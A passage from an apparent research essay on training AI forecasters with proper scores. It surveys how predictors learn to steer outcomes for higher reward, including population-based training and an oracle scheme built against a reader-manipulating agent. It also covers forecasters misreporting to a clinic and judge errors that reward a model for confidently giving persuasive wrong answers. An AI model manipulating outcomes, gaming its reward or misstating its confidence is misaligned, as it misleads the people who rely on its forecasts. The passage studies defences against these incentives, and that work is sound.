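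A large trader can still make the public forecast inaccurate. Suppose she has half the weight and many tiny traders share the rest. With the same f, the tiny traders report 80.4%, which is the true probability, but she reports 83.8%, which raises the public forecast to 82.1%. A company that builds a "market" from many copies of one model should check whether the copies act separately, since an update that rewards their combined influence would make them act as one large trader.

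### How an outer training loop brings the incentive back

A safe update inside a training run can lose its effect if something outside the run selects for high scores. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with population-based training in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. This method trains several learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

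In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero. Predicting zero for both was best at the current step, but predicting more than 0.5 for one made the other less variable at the next step, and so easier to predict. Learners almost never learned to exploit this under ordinary gradient descent, but they often did under population-based training, especially in large populations with frequent selection. Population-based training copies the learners that perform best, which favored those that had made their own later predictions easier.

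A second test showed that training an agent to maximize only the current round's reward does not guarantee that it will ignore later rounds. Krueger and colleagues gave such an agent an option that lost half a point immediately and gained a full point in the next round, so it should have refused. Population-based training again often produced agents that accepted. So did Q-learning without any outer loop, in three of the five runs they display. An agent that usually accepts is often receiving the point from its previous acceptance when it accepts again, and Q-learning can wrongly credit that point to the current choice.

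The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that whatever one learner gains by changing its environment goes to the next. It brought the behaviour close to the level of ordinary training in both tests, although agents in small populations with frequent selection still accepted up to 20% of the time. The method didn't work well in a simulation of news recommendation. There, population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers more. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, this extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60%, so weak systems might pass a test that stronger ones would fail.

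The same can happen to forecasters. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that if a search over training settings ranked methods by their accumulated scores, it would favour those that exploit their influence on the outcome.

### Scoring only forecasts that nobody saw

A trainer can remove the influence itself by scoring only forecasts that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design a counterfactual oracle. It works as follows:

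1. The agent gives its forecast.
2. With a small probability, the system hides the forecast from everyone. An automatic program waits for the outcome and pays the agent a proper score.
3. Otherwise, the agent receives nothing and its episode ends. Only then do people see the forecast.

The agent is scored only when nobody reads its report, so the forecast can't affect the event in those cases, and the agent does best by reporting the probability of the event given that nobody reads the report. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the scheme for an extremely capable agent that would manipulate its readers if doing so could increase its reward. The guarantee assumes that the agent can't manipulate the automatic program and that its reward ends with the episode.

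The drawback is that the forecast describes a world in which nobody saw it. Suppose the bank has a 5% chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing. The oracle reports 5%, and publishing that figure raises the chance to 8.5%. The report is inaccurate, but the bank is much safer than after an accurate report of 90%. People often want such a gap in warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that someone who asks an oracle about future risks wants self-defeating forecasts. It proposes a variant in which forecasts are hidden only in the world model that the agent uses for planning.

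Learning is also slow, because the agent learns only from hidden forecasts. If the system hides 1% of them, an advantage that takes 340 scored events to detect requires about 34,000 questions. Some hidden forecasts would have been useful, such as a warning about a patient. When a forecast is hidden, the people in charge also have to let the event resolve. If they want to know whether a treatment would work, they must try it without seeing the forecast. They can't simply ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be forecasting what happens after people read the second one's answer.

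Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was public, the company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast. The error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, as intended, but the error on public ones did not. For example, a company that would have earned 6 without a public forecast received a forecast of 6 and then earned 7.8. A public forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate.

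### Asking what would happen after each action

Many forecasts influence events only through someone's decision, so the trainer can ask for a separate forecast for each possible decision. In the intensive care example, the agent would report a 90% risk of death without extra care and 20% with it. Both numbers remain correct whatever the doctors do, although no single forecast was correct. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that, if one knows only which variables can affect which, an accurate conditional forecast is certain to exist exactly when the chosen condition blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome.

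This can fail when the condition is too coarse. Hudson imagines a professor who asks how much he would enjoy lunch at each of several restaurants. A forecast that he won't enjoy one of them might lead him to order something cheap there, so the forecast still affects the meal. He would have to ask about each dish at each restaurant. For a public forecast, the condition can be the published number, with the agent privately telling the newspaper the chance of a run after each figure it might print. The newspaper would then know all three fixed points and could choose 10%.

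Nobody can check forecasts for actions that weren't taken, so an agent can gain by misreporting them. Hudson retells an example from Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), adapted here to a clinic. One treatment helps 50% of patients and the other helps 25%. The clinic uses the treatment with the better forecast and gives the forecaster a log score for the result. If she forecasts both honestly, the clinic uses the better treatment, and her expected score is −0.693 because that treatment has a 50% chance of helping. If she claims that the better treatment helps only 20% and forecasts the worse one honestly, the clinic uses the worse one and never tests her false forecast. Her expected score rises to −0.562 because the worse treatment's result is easier to predict.

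Othman and Sandholm prove that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when the clinic always chooses the option that a single forecaster rates best. Any method that does prevent it must drop one of these conditions.

### Randomizing, sharing the goal and removing the reward for predictability

The clinic could give up always choosing the best-looking treatment. Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a decision maker can elicit honest forecasts for every action if she takes each one with some positive probability. She divides the score by the probability of the action she took. If the clinic uses treatment a with probability d(a), the forecaster's expected payment is

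Σₐ d(a)·S(pₐ, qₐ)/d(a) = Σₐ S(pₐ, qₐ).

The forecaster gains nothing by changing the probability that the clinic chooses each treatment, because that probability cancels out of the expected payment. But the clinic must sometimes use the worse treatment on purpose. If it does so for 1% of patients, their results are weighted a hundredfold, which makes the payments very noisy. Hudson adds that people may be unable to commit to a terrible action even with a tiny probability, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose.

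The clinic could instead pay the expert more for better results. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) let the expert choose the action and pay her in proportion to the decision maker's utility, which gives both the same goal. In the example, the better treatment earns the expert twice as much. However, the decision maker must be able to say what she values, and the arrangement can fail if the outcome changes her values or her ability to report them. The decision maker also gets only the expert's choice of action, not a reliable probability.

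Boeken and colleagues show that adding a suitably scaled proper score to the payment can give the forecaster the missing incentive to be accurate. Suppose she earns one point for each patient who recovers plus k times the Brier score. This works like the correctness-plus-Brier reward for language models, with a recovery in place of a right answer. For k up to 1, she therefore wants the clinic to use the better treatment. At k = 5, honest forecasts would earn her an average of −0.75 from the better treatment and −0.69 from the worse one, so she would again have a reason to mislead the clinic.

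Their other remedy scores the forecaster with an unbiased estimate of the gap between her forecast and the resulting distribution, which removes the reward for making the outcome more predictable. For a yes/no event, this estimate can come from two independent results, y₁ and y₂, that follow the same report. The score −(p − y₁)(p − y₂) then averages −(p − q)², where p is the reported probability and q is the event's actual probability given that report.

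This would move even an agent trained by policy gradient toward 0.8 in the opening example, because reporting 0.8 earns 0 and reporting 0.9 earns −0.0064. It requires at least two comparable results, so it may work for a hospital but not for an election. It also leaves the agent indifferent between the bank's fixed points. In the clinic, the forecaster would no longer gain by lying about the better treatment, but she wouldn't be penalized for the lie if the clinic then used the other treatment.

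### Competing predictors

Hudson keeps the proper score and adds a second forecaster. Each forecaster receives her score minus the other's, as in the relative payments that make simultaneous forecasters honest. If one of them steers the clinic toward a more predictable treatment, both scores rise equally, so the difference stays the same.

The clinic also needs a rule for conflicting forecasts. Hudson's main proposal is an optimistic rule. The clinic believes the more favourable forecast for each treatment, then picks the treatment that looks best. The table shows the results for the clinic example under the log score. Ann's forecasts are honest except where stated.

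| Ann's claim | Ben's claim | Treatment used | Ann's own score | Ann's score minus Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | Better | −0.693 | 0 |
| Better treatment helps 20% | Honest | Better | −0.916 | −0.223 |
| Worse treatment helps 60% | Honest | Worse | −0.815 | −0.253 |
| Better treatment helps 20% | Same as Ann | Worse | −0.562 | 0 |

In the last row, the two forecasters together mislead the clinic, but neither profits. Either could gain 0.223 by telling the truth, since the clinic would then believe the truthful forecast and use the better treatment. Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action she would prefer if she knew the true probabilities, and all forecasts for that action are honest. He also proves that any scoring rule that treats all outcomes the same and all forecasters the same must be zero-sum to achieve this, so a developer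 is unlikely to achieve it by accident.

Forecasts for the other actions can still be wrong, but not so wrong that a rival could profit by exposing the errors. A decision maker who needs those forecasts to be accurate, for instance to train another system, can choose randomly among the actions she considers acceptable. Honest reporting is then strictly best for those actions, and unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this approach never requires her to take a catastrophic action. She can handle a large set of actions by repeatedly splitting it in half, so 1,000 actions need about ten comparisons.

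The main weakness is the assumption that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Real predictors make different mistakes, and an optimistic rule follows whichever one overestimates. A clinic comparing many treatments may often choose one that a predictor has honestly overrated. Averaging the forecasts reduces this problem, and Hudson proves that it preserves the guarantee for two forecasters whose client has ordinary expected-utility preferences. With three or more, one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the others, so the guarantee then requires either forecasters who can coordinate or a little randomness in whose forecasts count.

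The same subtraction helps with a single published forecast. Suppose a model samples reports of 0.8 and 0.9, and the trainer publishes one at random and scores both against the outcome. If the fixed point is 0.8, the report of 0.8 scores higher by 0.010 on average when she publishes it and by 0.006 when she publishes the other. RLOO, the policy gradient that subtracts the mean reward of the other outputs, already computes this difference if all the outputs share one outcome. It would therefore move the model's reports toward 0.8, but it would move them toward 0.9 if every output had its own audience and outcome. A trainer choosing between saved versions of a model could take the same precaution by scoring all of them on the outcomes that one version's forecasts produced.

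### Tests on trained predictors

Hudson tested the zero-sum score on neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly initialized network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker usually chose the actions that looked best given the forecasts. Hudson let the training gradient pass through the forecasts' effect on the decision maker's choice, to create an incentive to steer that choice.

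Without a remedy, the predictors became very accurate about the actions the decision maker took. Their accuracy over all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and her results stopped improving. The more wrong a forecast for an action became, the more training rewarded keeping her away from that action, which increased the error further. With the zero-sum score, accuracy over all actions and the decision maker's results both kept improving.

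Hudson also further trained predictors that had already learned to steer. Competing against a frozen copy with identical forecasts worked about as well as cutting the gradient through the decision. This matches the algebra, because the copy's score cancels the steering term and leaves the slope G″(p)(f(p) − p). Competing against a slightly different version of the same network, made by randomly switching off some of its units, removed steering faster and more completely. Hudson suggests that this competition led the decision maker to try a wider range of actions. The results held with the Brier score, with averaged forecasts and with more than two competitors.

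Armstrong and O'Rourke tested counterfactual scoring on a similarly small scale in their company example, and Krueger and colleagues did the same for context swapping in simulations. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit data to study repeated retraining, but simulated how loan applicants would respond to the classifier. Neither these experiments nor Hudson's involved a language model or real people reacting to forecasts. Hudson's setup also made learning unusually easy, because the gradient included the exact effect of each predictor's forecast on the decision. A model in ordinary use would have to learn this effect from noisy outcomes.

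## Whether the trained report is the agent's belief

The methods above aim at accurate reports, but an honest report has to match what the agent believes. A weather forecaster has a belief about rain before anyone pays her, and a proper score gives her a reason to state it. Training a language model changes its parameters until its stated probabilities score well, and it isn't obvious that the model has a separate belief for them to match.

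On one view, which I'll call the behavioural account, an agent's belief is the probability that best predicts its choices, given the information it has. Savage's theory of subjective probability likewise identifies a person's belief with the odds at which she would act. On the behavioural account, a trained report is the agent's belief if it uses all the agent's information and fits its choices.

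The other view is that the agent has an internal estimate, a state of its network that tracks how likely an answer is to be right and influences what the agent does. The report is then one of the agent's outputs, and training can move it toward or away from that estimate.

Suppose a model's internal state separates answers with a 90% chance of being right from equally common answers with a 50% chance, but the model reports 70% for all of them. These reports are calibrated, but their average Brier score is −0.21, and the model could score −0.17 by reporting 90% and 50%. Training that reached the optimum would close this gap, so with correct labels the two accounts should eventually agree. They disagree when training stops early or the labels are wrong.

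### Training to predict the judge

A proper score compares the report with a recorded label, which may contain errors. Suppose a judge accepts wrong answers 20% of the time and rejects right ones 5% of the time. If an answer has a chance q of being right, the judge accepts it with probability

0.95q + 0.20(1 − q) = 0.20 + 0.75q.

An agent that is 90% sure its answer is right should therefore report 0.875, and one that is 10% sure should report 0.275. Even an agent certain that its answer is wrong should report 0.20. Training teaches the agent to predict the judge's verdict, so its reports are too high when it is less than 80% sure and too low when it is more than 80% sure.

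An evaluation that uses the same judge won't reveal the problem. If half the answers have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 10% chance, the ideal reports have an ECE of zero against the judge's labels and 0.10 against the truth. A user who knows the error rates can recover the probability that an answer is right by subtracting 0.20 from the report and dividing by 0.75, but only if the judge's error rates are the same for every kind of answer.

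A judge that accepts wrong answers does more damage when its labels also train the answers. Suppose it accepts one type of persuasive wrong answer 60% of the time. Under the correctness-plus-Brier reward, an answer whose stated confidence matches its chance of acceptance earns the square of that chance on average. The persuasive wrong answer earns 0.36, while a real attempt with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.33, so the model does best by giving the wrong answer and stating 60% confidence in it.

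When training RLCR, Damani and colleagues found that label errors from checking mathematics could destabilize training, so they kept only problems with numerical answers. For HotpotQA they required an exact text match, which can reject a correct answer worded differently. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, instead used a language model as the judge, so that "the FBI" would count as "Federal Bureau of Investigation". This avoids that kind of error but can introduce others.

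On the behavioural account, a report of 27.5% can express a sincere belief about whether the judge will accept the answer, but that is of little use to a user who asked whether the answer is right.

### Five measures of confidence

If one probability guided everything a model does, these five measures would roughly agree:

- the confidence it states
- the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer
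- the estimate of a probe that reads its hidden states
- how often it gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly
- the odds at which it chooses to answer instead of abstaining

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues examined the probability of the token that states a model's final decision after it has reasoned in writing. They sampled 64 outputs per question from three Qwen3 models. The models made many mistakes, yet between 94.6% and 99.9% of the decision tokens, depending on the model and dataset, had a probability above 0.99.

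Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different decision. The model switched to that decision at least 92% of the time, with a probability close to 1. The decision token therefore seems to copy the conclusion of the reasoning, and its probability shows how clearly the text implies that conclusion. They ran these tests on the models before further training. Correctness-only training with GRPO then improved accuracy but left the token probabilities clustered near 1.

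Their remedy trains the decision token toward certainty when the decision is right and toward an even split when it is wrong. It reduced the ECE in every setting they tested. But with two options and a chance q of being right, the best token probability under this loss is (1 + q)/2. Even with perfect training, a model that is right 70% of the time should therefore settle at 85%, which is overconfident.

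Token probabilities are more informative when the model answers without reasoning first. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer four-choice factual questions by writing a single number. After a standard rescaling, the token probabilities had an ECE of 0.046 and separated right answers from wrong ones very well (AUROC 0.90).

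Damani and colleagues' results also show that reasoning doesn't always erase this information. The table compares three measures for their correctness-only models with the RLCR models' stated confidence.

| Measure | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Mathematics AUROC | Mathematics ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only, stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Correctness-only, answer tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
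| Correctness-only, linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

On HotpotQA, the correctness-only model's stated confidence was useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but the probabilities of its answer tokens did this slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did for RLCR's answers. So the correctness-only model had information about its mistakes that it didn't state. On mathematics, its token probabilities were nearly useless too and the probe did better, so no single internal measure was best on both tasks.

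A probe can be better calibrated than a model's stated confidence without revealing a hidden belief. Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to forecast events. Its forecasts at 93% stated confidence were right 70% of the time. A probe cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.093 to 0.044, but the probe and the stated confidence separated right forecasts from wrong ones about equally well, both with an AUROC of about 0.76. The probe's advantage was therefore mostly in how its scores were scaled, and recalibrating the stated confidence might have achieved much the same. The probe was also trained on the judge's labels, so it would reproduce the judge's errors.

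*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses agreement between samples as the measure of internal confidence, but agreement depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the outputs are. When Sarfati and colleagues raised the temperature, the share of samples giving the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed near 37% and stated confidence near 50%. Someone who equates belief with agreement therefore has to say which temperature reveals the agent's belief.

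### Choices and the internal signal behind them

The behavioural account depends most on what the agent chooses. Kumaran and colleagues recorded GPT-4o's confidence, then asked it the same questions with an option to abstain. It abstained on 57% of them, and its earlier token-based confidence predicted when it would abstain far better than question difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. That figure partly reflects the prompt, which included the phrase "better to be safe than sorry".

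Kumaran and colleagues found that in all four models they analysed, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after accounting for token probabilities, although it was worse than token probabilities at identifying right answers. They also decoded the models' activations and concluded that both measures only partly reflect a richer internal state. If a model's choices define its belief, neither measure exactly matches that belief.

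They then tested for a causal effect in Gemma 3 27B by adding a "high confidence" or "low confidence" pattern to its activations. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest low-confidence pattern and 7.0% with the strongest high-confidence pattern. This supports the internal-estimate account, because changing an internal signal changed what the model did. But they built the patterns by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in abstaining, so the patterns may partly encode a preference for answering. Their statistical analysis attributed about two thirds of the effect to changes in confidence and a quarter to changes in the rule for using confidence to decide whether to abstain.

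Choices are also sensitive to wording. When Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain below a given confidence, the prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma, and they had to pick a better one from 20 paraphrases. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) raises a similar problem with stated confidence, which most benchmarks measure with a single prompt. A probability that changes with the question's wording is a poor candidate for a belief, whichever account one prefers.

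### Consistency across reasoning chains

In the first of two consistency checks, Damani and colleagues had the RLCR-trained model analyse the same answer several times and state a confidence after each analysis. On most questions across seven datasets, the stated confidences varied little. Averaging them improved the Brier score only modestly, which is consistent with their small variation. This makes the report look less like a random product of one chain of reasoning, but a model that reported 62% for every answer would also pass the test, because its confidence would never vary.

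If only one answer to a question can be right, the model's average confidences in different answers shouldn't add up to more than 100%. The totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but went above it on unfamiliar datasets, though less than with correctness-only training. An agent that acted on confidences totaling more than 100% could accept bets that were sure to lose money. If it paid 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if one answer is right, and 60 cents for a similar ticket on a rival answer, it would lose at least 30 cents, because at most one ticket would pay out.

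A model's confidences in conflicting answers to the same question can add up to more than 100% even when its reports are calibrated. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence. Whenever two of its samples disagree, their confidences add up to 140%. Each report reflects only the reasoning in its own sample, without taking into account that the other sample reached a different answer. On the behavioural account, it may be more accurate to attribute a belief to the model together with the text it has just written than to the model alone.

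### Stated and internal confidence before and after training

The studies discussed here don't apply all five measures to one model before and after proper-score training. In the closest comparison, Sarfati and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on unfamiliar competition mathematics before and after training with DCPO, which trains reasoning and stated confidence separately. DCPO aims at calibration, though not necessarily through a proper score.

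| Qwen3-8B | AUROC, probe | AUROC, best other measure | ECE, probe | ECE, best other measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DCPO | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| After DCPO | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

The probe's advantage in ranking answers shrank by more than half, and its advantage in calibration disappeared. Both changes would be expected if calibration training brings a model's outputs closer to what its hidden states reveal. But in both cases the best measure for ranking, other than the probe, was token probability, and the 0.125 is for stated confidence after a further adjustment, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training on stated confidence.

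*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tests this link more directly by training models to state a probe's estimate. For Qwen3-14B, the expected calibration error of the stated confidence fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on familiar kinds of questions and from 0.542 to 0.113 on unfamiliar ones. The model had been overconfident even though its network already contained the information needed for much better reports. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) also uses estimates from internal representations as training feedback.

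A defender of the internal-estimate account can say that such training teaches a model to state what it already believed. On the behavioural account, the probe's number was a belief only if the model's choices already depended on it. Kumaran and colleagues' steering results suggest that choices depend on some internal confidence signal. But those experiments used off-the-shelf models, and nobody has shown that a probe for correctness reads the same signal.

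### How much evidence lies behind a probability

Even an honest probability leaves out part of what an agent believes. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a predictor that reports a 50% chance of heads. It may know that the coin is fair, or it may be unable to tell which way the coin is biased. In the extreme case where the coin has either two heads or two tails, one toss would show which, while tossing a coin it knows to be fair would teach the predictor nothing. Someone deciding whether to gather more evidence needs to know which kind of uncertainty the 50% reflects.

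An obvious solution is to ask for a second-order report, a distribution over the possible values of the chance, and to score that. But suppose the agent's own distribution has mean m. Whatever distribution R it reports, its expected score is

m·S(R, 1) + (1 − m)·S(R, 0).

Only the mean of the agent's belief appears in this formula. The agent that knows the coin is fair and the agent that suspects two heads or two tails both have m = 0.5, so they expect the same score from every possible report. If their honest reports differ, no rule can make honesty the single best choice for both agents.

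Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, reach this conclusion for predictions of both categories and numbers. Their theorem for categories is slightly too strong, because it also rules out scoring rules that are proper but not strictly proper. Applying the Brier score to the mean of the reported distribution satisfies their first set of conditions and is proper, but it gives no incentive to report anything beyond the mean honestly. Bengs and colleagues suggest that learning this kind of uncertainty requires a prior, an assumption about which chances are plausible before seeing the data.

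Johnson and colleagues separate the two kinds of uncertainty when each question has two independent outcomes. They train a model with the log score to predict both outcomes together. The chance of two heads in two tosses is 25% for the fair coin and 50% for the coin with two identical sides. Subtracting the square of the chance of one head (0.25 for both coins) gives the variance of the unknown chance, which is 0 for the fair coin and 0.25 for the other. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) confirms that a model trained with the log score on only one outcome per question can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

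This works for photographs that two people label independently, but not for an election. It also doesn't work for a language model's answer, because grading the same answer twice only measures how consistent the grader is. RLCR's stable confidences don't solve this problem, because a model could state 50% every time for both coins.

### An experiment to separate the two accounts

A useful experiment would deliberately make the trained report differ from the chance that an answer is right, then see which of the two guides the model's choices:

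1. Choose mathematics problems with numerical answers, so that a program can check them almost perfectly. Freeze the model's answers, and use a probe to estimate how likely each is to be right.
2. Train only the stated confidence, using the Brier score and labels with deliberate errors. Accept 20% of wrong answers and reject 5% of right ones, at random.
3. On new questions, including unfamiliar subjects, offer the model bets at various prices. Some pay a dollar if the answer is really right, and others pay a dollar if the faulty checker accepts it. Never train the model on the bets.

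The model has learned to state about 27.5% for answers that have a 10% chance of being right. The table shows what it should do when a bet costs 20 cents.

| What guides the model's choices | Buys the bet on the truth | Buys the bet on the checker |
|---|---|---|
| The trained report, for every purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Separate estimates of the truth and the checker | No | Yes |
| An internal estimate that training left unchanged | No | No |

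The first pattern would favour the behavioural account, since the report would also predict the model's choices. The third would favour the internal-estimate account, since the model would report one probability and act on another. In the second, the report would be a belief about the checker, and anyone who took it as a belief about the truth would be mistaken.

The third pattern could also mean that the model hadn't connected the bet with the labels from its training, so the experimenter should tell it the checker's error rates in some runs. She could then steer the internal signal, as Kumaran and colleagues did, and see whether the bets and the report change together. She would also need a control model trained on correct labels, which should refuse both bets at 20 cents. If it buys them, the bets measure something other than belief, such as a taste for gambling.
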